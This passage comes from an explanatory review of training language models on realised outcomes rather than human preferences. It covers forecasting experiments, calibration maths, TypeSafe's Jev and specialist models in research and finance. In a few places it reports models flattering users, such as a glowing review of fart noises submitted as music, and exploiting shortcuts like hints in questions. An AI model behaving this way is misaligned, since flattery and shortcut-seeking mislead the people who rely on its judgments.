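| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who answered 28.5% every time would score 0.204. All five rewards improved the original model. Beta(8,8) improved it least and left it nearly as badly calibrated as before. That makes sense because the rule gives little weight to forecasts far from 50%, and most of the events were unlikely.

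Training with the Brier score as the reward and training with the logarithmic score produced almost equal accuracy, but the sources of improvement differed. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each improvement into less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low across the board), less noise (scatter unrelated to what happens) and more information (forecasts that move with the outcome). Less bias accounted for more than half of the estimated gain under both rewards. More information lowered the original model's Brier score by an estimated 3.7% under the Brier reward and 1.3% under the logarithmic reward. Less noise lowered it by an estimated 0.4% under the Brier reward and 2.6% under the logarithmic reward.

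When the researchers repeated these two conditions with three random seeds each, the small difference in Brier score reversed, to 0.166 for the Brier reward and 0.165 for the logarithmic one, and the average AUCs were identical. The contrast between information and noise remained. The logarithmic reward still gave better calibration on average, although one of its three runs was worse calibrated than one of the Brier runs. Turtel and colleagues suggest that a noisier forecaster may suit a user who can average several forecasts, and a steadier one a user who acts on each forecast alone. The steadier forecaster would therefore suit a lender who runs a model once per application.

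Three of the five rewards had only one training run. The amount of computation also varied, because the model trained on Beta(8,8) wrote about seven times as much per forecast as the one trained on the spherical score. All five rewards came from outcomes, so the experiment did not test how any of them compares with human preferences.

### Almeida's case against RLHF

Diogo Almeida worked on InstructGPT and ChatGPT at OpenAI and is now chief executive of TypeSafe AI. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a write-up of a conference talk, sets out Almeida's argument that RLHF suits assistance but not automation. Part of an assistant's job is to satisfy the person it works with. Automated software runs with nobody watching, so it needs to make correct decisions and reliably indicate when it might be wrong. Almeida's example is customer service, where companies let a model answer questions but keep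 expensive decisions for people.

In this account, preference training pulls the model away from what automation needs. According to a summary of this argument in Databricks' *What's Next After RLHF?*, raters prefer confident, fluent and agreeable answers, which pushes models away from hedging. Almeida adds that a reward model can easily recognise and penalise an expression of doubt. RLVR targets correctness instead, and Almeida wants a third target, calibrated decisions.

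The arithmetic of the rewards supports part of Almeida's argument, since a 0-or-1 reward leaves confidence untrained and a preference reward teaches calibration only if raters happen to reward it. The evidence in the talk is weaker. One example is a social-media post in which someone sent ChatGPT a recording of farting noises as original music and received a respectful review of its eerie atmosphere. AI Engineer adds that using human feedback in training does not mean that a person must supervise the finished model. InstructGPT's lower rate of made-up facts and the success of later recalibration also weaken the argument. Almeida is also selling an alternative, and so has a commercial interest in the argument.

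### Jev

That alternative is Jev, which TypeSafe released in early access in September 2026. A developer sends it some text or data with a set of questions, and Jev returns probabilities without writing any text. It can choose among named options, place something on a described scale, or give the probability that a statement is true. A lender could use Jev to estimate the probability that a file contains proof of income, proceed automatically if it is above 95%, and otherwise send the file to a credit officer. Jev cannot return an answer outside the permitted options, but it can choose the wrong one, so the claim in Almeida's launch post that it "can't" hallucinate does not mean that its answers are always correct.

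TypeSafe calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD), and its stated goal is calibration. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) points out that calibration is a property of groups of predictions and does not guarantee that any single answer is correct. TypeSafe has not published the algorithm, the architecture or the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether Jev learned from later events, such as repayments, or from questions that somebody had already labelled with answers.

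Antunes and colleagues explain the method behind eve-rlcd, an open project that shows how training on observed outcomes could work. The model picks option a with probability pₐ and receives the reward cₐ − pₐ, where cₐ is 1 if the option was right and 0 if not. Suppose borrowers repay 70% of the time, but the model picks "repay" 90% of the time. Picking "repay" then earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, and picking "default" earns 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so training moves probability from "repay" to "default". Once the model picks "repay" 70% of the time, both average rewards are zero and the probabilities stop moving.

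The general result takes one line. Write ∇ for the change in a quantity as the model's parameters change. Since p∇ln p = ∇p, the average update is

Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇ln pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (pₐ − cₐ)²

This is half the negative gradient of the Brier score summed over the options, so following it lowers the score. The subtracted number must be the model's actual probability of picking the option, and the update must treat the reward as fixed. If the model could choose what number to write, it would maximise its reward by writing 0.

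Antunes and colleagues recommend this kind of reinforcement learning when only the result of the chosen action is observed. A lender, for example, sees repayment only on the loans it approves. When the right label is known for every case, training directly on the Brier score reaches the same optimum without the randomness of sampling. They used this direct method for their court model.

The speed and price figures for Jev come mainly from its vendor, TypeSafe. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, says this is 40 to 200 times faster than leading language models on suitable questions, and lists a price of $0.042 per million input tokens with free output. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) sent 346,009 requests from outside the company, waited an average of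 0.36 seconds for a response and paid $9.15 in total. Their bill supports the listed price, although Almeida concedes that TypeSafe cannot prove the price isn't subsidised. Their average response time for Jev does not by itself test the claimed speed advantage over language models.

Deußer and colleagues also measured calibration on public datasets. When Jev chose among options, its ECE was 0.028 over 279,925 answers. It was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, usually slightly, but by a lot where accuracy was low. Its ECE reached 0.279 on a task of recognising emotions in short texts. When asked many yes-or-no questions about the same text, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 21%, although "yes" was right only 4% of the time. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites other evaluations in which the calibration of such decision models changed with the wording of the question.

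The comparison with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open language model, is the most informative about training. Deußer and colleagues gave Qwen the same questions and read the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, without letting it write anything. The two models were about equally well calibrated on average over 33 datasets, with an ECE of 0.075 for Qwen and 0.074 for Jev. Jev was more accurate on most of the datasets. It was also better calibrated when the researchers pooled all the multiple-option answers (0.028 against 0.063), largely because of a few big multilingual datasets. Since the two models differ in much besides their training signal, we cannot tell from this result what RLCD contributed.

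Those datasets contain known answers and human labels, so they do not test predictions of later events. TypeSafe has reported one comparison that comes closer to doing so. According to AI Engineer, the recruitment company Jack & Jill had Jev and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite shortlist the same candidates for 150 jobs. Jev's lists included 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, and Gemini's included 93.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Jev cut the token cost by 88%. The managers' requests are recorded events, but they are also the managers' preferences and do not show who went on to do the job well.

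## Does training on outcomes make better forecasters?

Forecasting tests a model's probabilities against later events, and prediction markets provide a demanding human benchmark. Most of the experiments below compare a model before and after training on outcomes. None also trained a copy of the model on human preferences, so they can show that training on outcomes improves forecasting, but not that it works better than training on preferences.

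### A small model against the market

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they drew a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 software-generated questions. They used each question once, in chronological order.

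The table shows results on 1,265 later questions, with missing answers counted as 50% forecasts. ReMax and modified GRPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms that, unlike standard GRPO, preserve the size of each forecasting error.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
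| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The ReMax model's lead over o1 was statistically significant, but part of it may come from combining seven forecasts. The modified GRPO model, whose listed result did not combine forecasts, was nearly as accurate as the ReMax model, but its lead over o1 was not significant.

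The researchers also simulated a one-share bet on every question, for the event if the model's probability was above the market price and against it if below. The ReMax model made $52 on bets costing $433, compared with $39 for o1. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. Where the market was confident, the model's bets did no better than chance. The simulation allowed one cent per trade for fees and price movements, but real trading could cost more.

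One of the baselines used DPO, but it may not have tested human preferences against outcomes. Turtel and colleagues do not describe its training pairs, but they cite their earlier Polymarket experiment, which ranked the model's own forecasts by their distance from the result. If they built the pairs the same way, no human preferences were involved, and the comparison is between algorithms that learn from the same outcomes. ReMax was the most accurate of the algorithms trained on the first 10,000 questions, with a Brier score of 0.199.

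### Why forecasts ran to 0 and 1

Standard GRPO divides rewards by their spread. When Turtel and colleagues kept this step, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. When they removed it, 7.9% were that extreme. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at an appearance with Emmanuel Macron, the model trained with the division described the chance as "almost zero" in its reasoning and answered 0.000.

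Dividing rewards by their spread favours overconfidence even when the model's forecasts for a loan applicant already cluster around the true repayment probability of 70%. Raising a forecast by one percentage point changes its Brier reward by about 0.006 if the applicant repays and 0.014 if the applicant defaults. The rewards are therefore more spread out after a default, so the division shrinks them more.

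Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the probability that training then aims for. With many attempts per question, and leaving out a tiny constant, it is

target for outcome k = (qₖ / σₖ) / Σⱼ (qⱼ / σⱼ)

where qₖ is the true probability of outcome k and σₖ is the spread of the rewards when k happens. For the loan, 0.7/0.006 against 0.3/0.014 gives a target of 84%. Once the forecasts cluster around 84%, the spreads change and the target becomes 93%. Each round multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the forecasts keep moving towards 100%. If the true probability were below 50%, the same process would drive them towards 0. The logarithmic score gives the same result.

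Some events really are nearly certain, so a high share of extreme forecasts does not by itself prove overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) avoided this problem in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* by using 10,000 artificial questions whose true probabilities they had set. A simple model trained with the division moved to the lowest or highest probability it could give, and its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

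Accuracy hardly changed. If a forecast above 50% counts as a yes, both versions were right 75% of the time on the artificial questions, and 67% and 68% of the time on the gene questions. A developer who counts only right answers, as is usual in mathematics training, would miss the problem. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with world events, where the division made the probabilities worse but left the model's top choices about as accurate.

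Training was still unstable without the division. The modified model sometimes switched into Chinese or broke off mid-word. Turtel and colleagues penalised nonsense, foreign-language passages and missing explanations, and stopped training early when necessary. With these safeguards and the larger set of questions, 13.1% of forecasts fell in the extreme ranges.

### Keeping the answers out

A model trained repeatedly on the same questions can memorise the answers. On a second pass through the loan files, a model that remembers who defaulted can reduce its error to zero, but this memory doesn't help it assess new applicants. Turtel and colleagues report severe overfitting from repeated passes but give no figures. The risk seems to depend on the data, since Bereket and Leskovec made 16 training passes through their gene experiments and still obtained calibrated forecasts for genes not seen in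 training.

Temporal leakage can make even a single pass misleading. Xu and colleagues distinguish feature leakage, in which the model's input contains later information, from parametric leakage, in which the pre-training data already included the outcome. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025), both kinds affected early studies that put language models close to the best human forecasters. Some of those studies also drew strong conclusions from too few questions.

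Researchers usually guard against parametric leakage by testing a model on events that happened after its release. Turtel and colleagues also made every test forecast after the last training question had resolved. To catch feature leakage, they had OpenAI's o3 look for headlines containing information from after the forecast date, and removed the affected questions from the test.

A less obvious leak comes from choosing only questions that have already resolved. Suppose people on a prediction market bet on whether a minister will resign before December, and a researcher collects resolved questions in June. A resignation in March would resolve the question at once, but it can't resolve to "no" until December. If it has resolved by June, the answer is therefore almost certainly "yes". Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

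Searching the web for old news is risky too, because publishers update articles after the date shown on the page, and search engines may rank results using later information. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and withheld anything from the last month before an event resolved. Some of their automatically written questions contained hints about the answer, and training on them without removing the hints made the model a worse forecaster, possibly because it had learned to look for hints.

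Strict filters can also remove useful evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let their model search the live web, but blocked prediction-market sites, removed material dated after the forecast and used Claude Haiku to check the rest. One question, with a cutoff of 11 June 2026, asked whether Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. The filter rejected the first two pages the model tried to open, leaving it to reason from the 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear deal and an article about the 2024 election. The model put the probability at 20%, and no meeting took place.

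These filters are unnecessary if the event has not happened yet. Han and colleagues used FutureWorld, the daily system introduced earlier, to train three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days. They then tested the original models and each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose with each day of training, while calibration error gradually fell. The researchers plot these changes without giving the numbers, so the size of each day's gain is hard to judge. In a separate five-day test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, all three trained models beat their originals and, in some cases, GPT-5.4 with web search.

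On average, about 36% of FutureWorld's questions had no available answer when the system checked the next evening. The system discarded them, so it learned only from events whose results appeared quickly. The models could also read prediction-market pages, which Han and colleagues acknowledge as a possible advantage, so some of the improvement may come from learning to find the crowd's forecast.

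### Trained forecasters and the models of 2026

OpenAI's o1 dates from 2024, so beating it is weak evidence that a model would beat current ones. Scores from different papers can't be ranked against each other, because some question sets are harder than others. For example, the market's Brier score was 0.151 on Turtel and colleagues' questions and 0.189 on Afifi and colleagues'. The useful comparisons test the trained model and its rivals on the same questions.

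Chandak and colleagues built OpenForecaster by training Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions that other models wrote from news articles. The questions were open-ended, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025, because a model can easily get a yes-or-no question right through faulty reasoning. The reward combined correctness with the Brier score. Rewarding correctness alone harmed calibration, and rewarding the Brier score alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions. On events from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster matched much larger proprietary models. An earlier version of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* also lists OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B among the models it matched. The team's post *OpenForecaster* reports higher accuracy than models with over 100 billion parameters on 86 questions from FutureX, a forecasting benchmark,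 but the comparison included only models released before April 2025.

Outcome training also helps larger models. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, written with the forecasting company Mantic, reports that it raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 38.6 to 45.8, where higher is better. Forecasting the previous tournament's rate of "yes" answers for every question scores 22.3. The trained model did about as well as the best general models in that test. Afifi and colleagues report that the same training added about 7 points when the model received research notes and 3 when it did not.

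Those notes were fixed before training. Ye and colleagues instead trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search for information itself. They had it forecast each event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training cases. The table gives results for events between March and May 2026. Its Brier scores add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so they can reach 2 and are not comparable with the scores above.

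| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo, Brier score | FutureX, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with BLF, a search procedure that leaves the model unchanged | 0.671 | 0.592 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's training method | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with AlphaBet training | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.663 | 0.514 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high setting | 0.624 | 0.497 |

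After AlphaBet training, GLM-4.5-Air matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the first benchmark and came close to it on the second. OpenForecaster's method also trains on outcomes, but it made the model worse on the first benchmark. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the method has the model learn from articles chosen in advance. The model trained this way used its search tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Without any training, the BLF search procedure achieved more than half of AlphaBet's improvement on the first benchmark but only about a quarter on the second.

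To find out what AlphaBet had learned, Ye and colleagues collected the articles that it and the untrained model had found, and gave them to several models that could not search. AlphaBet's articles improved every model's Brier score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, AlphaBet scored about 0.06 better than the untrained model, so most of its improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.612 using AlphaBet's articles, against 0.628 for AlphaBet itself (lower is better).

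Afifi and colleagues report that their trained version of Qwen3.5-35B outscored every leading model they tested. On 265 questions, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, and it cost about 5% as much. A difference of 0.002 on so few questions is too small to establish a lead, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than both. The questions were difficult because the researchers had excluded those on which the market was nearly certain. The evidence for better calibration is stronger. Training reduced the model's expected calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raised the share of questions it answered from 79% to nearly all.

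The models in that test could not see the market price. When Afifi and colleagues revealed it, all the models scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189, but none reliably beat the market. Hiding the price worsened the leading models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training the researchers measured. A user who can look up a market price therefore gains more from it than from switching to a trained forecaster. Most business decisions, such as those on individual loans, have no such market.

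Outcome training can thus help a cheaper model forecast nearly as well as general models from late 2025 and early 2026, but these comparisons leave out the strongest general models of late 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a round-up of eleven analyses, places AI forecasters above the general public, near the combined forecast of the Metaculus community and below professional forecasters.

### Could recalibration achieve as much?

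If much of the improvement is in the probabilities, correcting the forecasts afterwards may take less computation than retraining the model, much as Antunes and colleagues rescaled the confidence of their court model. The correction is also fitted to outcomes, but it leaves the model unchanged, so it works even on commercial models whose parameters are secret.

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested the idea on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. One of their corrections, isotonic regression, fits a rising step curve that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies. Another is a separate language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on outcomes and human forecasts, which takes the question and the first forecast and gives a new probability. The table compares two models with their outcome-trained versions, OpenForecaster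 and the model from Turtel and colleagues' *Future-as-Label*. The last column covers 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market that supplied no data for the corrections.

| Forecaster | Brier score, uncorrected | After isotonic regression | After the calibrator | Kalshi, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.185 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.258 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.244 |
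| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.238 |
| Future-as-Label 32B | 0.137 | 0.134 | 0.132 | 0.258 |

On the first set of questions, simple recalibration matched or beat outcome training. When trained and untrained models received the same correction, the trained ones led by at most 0.003. However, the test favoured recalibration, because Dai and colleagues fitted the corrections to earlier questions from the same two platforms, while the trained forecasters had learned mostly from questions based on news articles.

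On Kalshi, isotonic regression did not improve Qwen3-8B's score and worsened Qwen3-32B's from 0.238 to 0.244. The calibrator still helped, with scores of 0.235 for Qwen3-8B and 0.228 for Qwen3-32B. Outcome training did not transfer reliably either. OpenForecaster beat the model it was trained from, but the Future-as-Label model did worse than Qwen3-32B.

Rescaling a model's probabilities keeps events in the same order, so it can't help the model recognise which of two events is likelier. Qwen3-8B's AUC, which measures this ability, rose only from 0.633 to 0.638 after isotonic regression. OpenForecaster's AUC was 0.663, so outcome training had taught it to distinguish events somewhat better. But averaging ten forecasts from Qwen3-8B without outcome training gave almost the same AUC, 0.661. For the larger model, averaging reached 0.700, compared with 0.677 for Future-as-Label.

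The AlphaBet experiment suggests that recalibration could recover part of the benefit of training a model that does its own searches. When neither version saw any articles, the trained model's Brier score was 0.035 better than the original's. Some of that advantage may come from a general correction of biases in the model's forecasts, which recalibration could also make. The advantage grew to about 0.06 when both versions read the same articles, which suggests that the trained model also used the evidence better.

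Outcomes may not be the best labels for forecasting, because each one is partly luck. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better results from training on prices in busy prediction markets than on final outcomes. A price of 70% gives the model a steadier target than a 1 or a 0, although a model that learns to match prices will also copy the market's mistakes. When Dai and colleagues trained a calibrator to correct Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts, using human forecasts as well as outcomes lowered the Brier score slightly, from 0.128 to 0.125. These human judgements differ from preference comparisons because they are probabilities for the event itself, and traders on Polymarket lose money when they are wrong.

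## Do outcome-trained specialists judge better in research, finance and medicine?

Small models trained on past results or decisions have outscored much larger general models, and sometimes human experts, at judging research ideas and sorting financial documents. Training on outcomes explains only part of this advantage. Some of the labels in these studies record a person's decision, and the small models were trained on thousands of examples from their field, while the general models were given only instructions.

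### Predicting which journal published a paper

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested whether a model can learn to judge research ideas from publication records. They sorted the journals of eight social-science fields into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". They used a language model to condense each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results, the authors and the journal. They then trained other models, by supervised fine-tuning, to read a pitch and name the journal's tier in one word. In management, the field they studied most closely, they trained on 4,479 pitches and tested on 120 others, 30 from each tier, all from articles published after June 2025.

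For comparison, 48 journal editors and editorial board members each rated eight pitches. Gong and colleagues also tested 174 junior researchers and 11 leading general models, which received written criteria for novelty and usefulness.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Three of the models before fine-tuning | 22.5% to 26.7% |
| General models, average of 11 | 31.1% |
| Best general model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
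| Individual experts, average | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of experts | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0% to 59.2% |

The experts' majority verdict covers only the 89 pitches without a tied vote. A bigger problem is that the experts rated how good each idea was but were scored on whether their ratings matched the journal's tier. Gong and colleagues had set the boundaries between tiers, and only the fine-tuned models had seen thousands of examples on either side of those boundaries. An expert who ranked every idea correctly but rarely gave the top grade would have scored badly.

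A test on pairs of pitches avoids this problem, because the model only has to pick the pitch from the higher tier. GPT-4.1 got 76.0% of 300 pairs right before fine-tuning and 84.3% afterwards, while GPT-5.2 got 78.7%. In the four-tier test, fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about chance to 55.0%. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to have learned mainly where the boundaries between tiers lie, and to a lesser extent which pitches rank higher. The experts did not take the pairs test.

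The general models often rated pitches too highly. Six of the 11 never rated a pitch "limited", although a quarter of the pitches belonged in that tier. Gong and colleagues suggest that preference training inflates models' ratings, but they did not compare any model before and after that training.

The fine-tuned models may be relying on superficial cues. Gong and colleagues argue that they can't be, since the untrained models scored no better than chance, but fine-tuning could teach a model which cues go with which tier. Topic is one possible cue, because some journals specialise, and the sociology list includes tourism journals. Study design is another possible cue. The pitches were meant to omit methods, but one published example describes an experiment that compared video gaming with volleyball on job applicants' CVs. When Gong and colleagues cut the pitches to 40 to 60 words, GPT-4.1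 fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%.

Fine-tuning also made confidence more informative. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.092 on average across the eight fields, compared with 0.626 for GPT-5.5. On average, 94.6% of the answers in each fine-tuned model's most confident tenth were right, so an editor could act on those and read the rest more carefully. But accurate models were not always well calibrated. In management, the most accurate model, Qwen3-4B, had an ECE of 0.358.

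Publication is a realised outcome for an author who wants to know which journal will take a paper, but for a funder who wants to know whether an idea is good, it records what editors and reviewers thought. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work. Editors' standards also change. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent test, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. The model trained on the older articles also rated about 50% too many pitches "exceptional".

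Publication records still differ from preference comparisons because the editors judged the research without seeing the model's answer, so a confident tone could not improve the label.

### Predicting which research idea works

The result of an experiment is closer to a fact. AI researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores. They choose the benchmarks and may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, but nobody's opinion of an idea changes its score.

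*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of methods compared in the same conference paper, and labelled the method that did better on more benchmarks as the winner. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used pairs from public leaderboards, each with the result on a single benchmark. Both studies removed the results from the descriptions and trained a model to pick the winner.

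| | Wen and colleagues | Mule and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.1 with a literature search | Qwen3-8B |
| Pairs for training | 6,000 | 10,619 |
| Pairs for testing | 1,585 | 869 |
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 51.9% | 20.1% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 77.0% | 77.1% |

Both groups showed each pair of ideas twice, with the order reversed, and counted it as correct only if the model picked the better idea both times. Independent random guesses would succeed 25% of the time under this rule, so the score of 20.1% is to be compared with 25% rather than 50%.

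Suppose a model's choice doesn't depend on the ideas, and it picks whichever comes first with probability b. To be right in both orders, it has to pick the first idea once and the second idea once, which happens with probability b(1 − b). That is 25% when b is 0.5, about 20% when b is 0.72, and zero when the model always picks the first idea. The untrained Qwen3-8B therefore scored about as well as a model that moderately favours one position regardless of the ideas.

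The training included every pair in both orders, which encouraged the model to lose that preference, and this accounts for part of the rise to 77.1%. GPT-5 is a more informative baseline, because it scored 61.1% under the same rule without fine-tuning, 16 percentage points lower. The 51.9% in Wen and colleagues' study is harder to interpret. For example, a model that always chose the longer description would be perfectly consistent, but it would score 50% if length had nothing to do with success.

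The fine-tuned model beat GPT-5 only in the domain it was trained on. Mule and colleagues trained it mostly on language-processing benchmarks, then tested it on 705 pairs of ideas from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. It scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning scored 3.6%, so the fine-tuned model was still less affected by the order in which the ideas were presented.

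The two studies also differ in how well they guard against temporal leakage. In Wen and colleagues' test, every pair included an idea published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, and the literature search returned only earlier papers. Mule and colleagues drew their main training and test ideas from the same years, so Qwen3-8B's pre-training data may have included some of the test papers. On the 52 pairs from other areas whose papers all dated from 2025 or later, the fine-tuned model got 28 right and GPT-5 got 25, too small a difference to mean much.

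Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs from their own specialities. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). The fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%), even though it had to choose correctly with each pair shown in both orders, while the researchers answered only once. Using the best researcher on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have given 27 correct answers. The system did well against experts, but the sample was small. It also picked the winner in 21 of 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and its baseline. Researchers had spent an average of more than 100 hours implementing each of those ideas, so even a moderately accurate forecast could be useful.

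Both models relied partly on shortcuts. Mule and colleagues' model was right 84.9% of the time when the newer idea had won and 69.7% when the older one had. In its training data, newer ideas won about three times as often. Wen and colleagues had a language model propose features that might predict the winner, such as greater complexity, and tested 289 of them. Their system's accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the feature correctly predicted the winner and 68.5% on the others, so it did not rely solely on any one feature.

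### Expert labels as a third signal

Some of the best evidence for specialist training in finance comes from a model trained on experts' judgments rather than on outcomes or preference comparisons. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, describes how a team at the investment firm Bridgewater trained a model to sort its investors' reading. In three of the six tasks, the model judges whether a document is relevant, for example to the future direction of interest rates. In the other three, it separates new analysis from repeated boilerplate. In one example, the investors marked an article about Donald Trump and Greenland as irrelevant, but one about shares falling after Trump threatened China with tariffs as relevant.

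The team trained Qwen3-235B, an open model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for agreeing with the labels. Bridgewater's investors supplied the correct answers for the test documents, which were new to the model.

| Model | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| General models with simple instructions | about 50% |
| Best general model with improved instructions | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
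| Qwen3-235B after standard reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B after the final training method | 84.7% |

The final model made 29.8% fewer errors than the best general model and cost 13.8 times less to run per task. It also passed the 80% mark that the investors wanted before trusting such a system in their daily work. The saving was similar in event forecasting, where Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports that an outcome-trained agent was roughly as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at its medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast.

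The Bridgewater team first bought labels from vendors whose staff were not investment experts. Models trained on these labels performed poorly, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. To save its experts' time, the team trained a model on the vendors' labels, had it label the same examples again, and asked an expert to choose the correct label wherever the two differed. This procedure catches isolated mistakes, but it can miss an error that the vendors made consistently, because the model would learn the error and repeat it.

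Like the journal editors, Bridgewater's investors judged the documents rather than the model's answers, so their labels did not record which answers readers preferred. A lender could likewise have credit officers mark which old files lacked proof of income. Training on those labels would not reward a model for praising the officer who reads its answer.

However, the 84.7% accuracy measures agreement with Bridgewater's investors, not investment returns, so it does not show whether the investors were right. If they overlooked a type of news that later moved the market, the model would learn to overlook it too, and the test would count that as correct. PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street's Own Data Just Beat GPT* similarly attributes the general models' failures to Bridgewater's private ways of working, not to a lack of financial knowledge.

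### Learning from market returns

Stock returns are a realised outcome, but a very noisy one. Suppose a sound judgement about a stock earns 0.05% a day on average, while unrelated news typically moves the price 2% up or down. Averaging over 1,600 independent days would shrink the noise only to the size of the gain. By comparison, a few dozen loans to each group are enough to distinguish borrowers who repay 90% of the time from those who repay 50%.

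Developers therefore adjust the reward to remove some of the noise. In *Trading-R1* (2025), a model chooses one of five recommendations, from "strong sell" to "strong buy", and the reward depends on the stock's return minus the market's return over the same period. If the stock rises 3% while the market rises 5%, a "buy" counts as wrong. A correct recommendation gets a larger reward when its strength matches the size of the move.

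*FinSMART* (2026) trains a model to read financial news and rewards it according to the stock's return on the day an article appears. That return follows the article's tone more closely than the next day's return does. The trading tests use the next day's return, so the model can't profit from a price change that has already happened. But training on the same-day return partly teaches the model to recognise good and bad news, which is easier than finding news that the stock's price doesn't yet reflect.

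The *FinSMART* reward also gives more for a correct prediction than it takes away for a wrong one. If a correct prediction earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 0.5, guessing at random between "up" and "down" would earn 0.25 on average. This kind of reward can make training more stable, but it doesn't teach a model to recognise when it has no useful information.

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) is the most direct test of training on returns. The researchers built a simulation of the large American companies in the S&P 500, in which a model can look up only the prices and news available on the decision date. They first fine-tuned models on worked examples of how to investigate a stock. Another model wrote these examples with hindsight, and the researchers kept cases that seemed predictable from the evidence available at the time. They then trained the models by reinforcement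 learning, with rewards based on realised returns.

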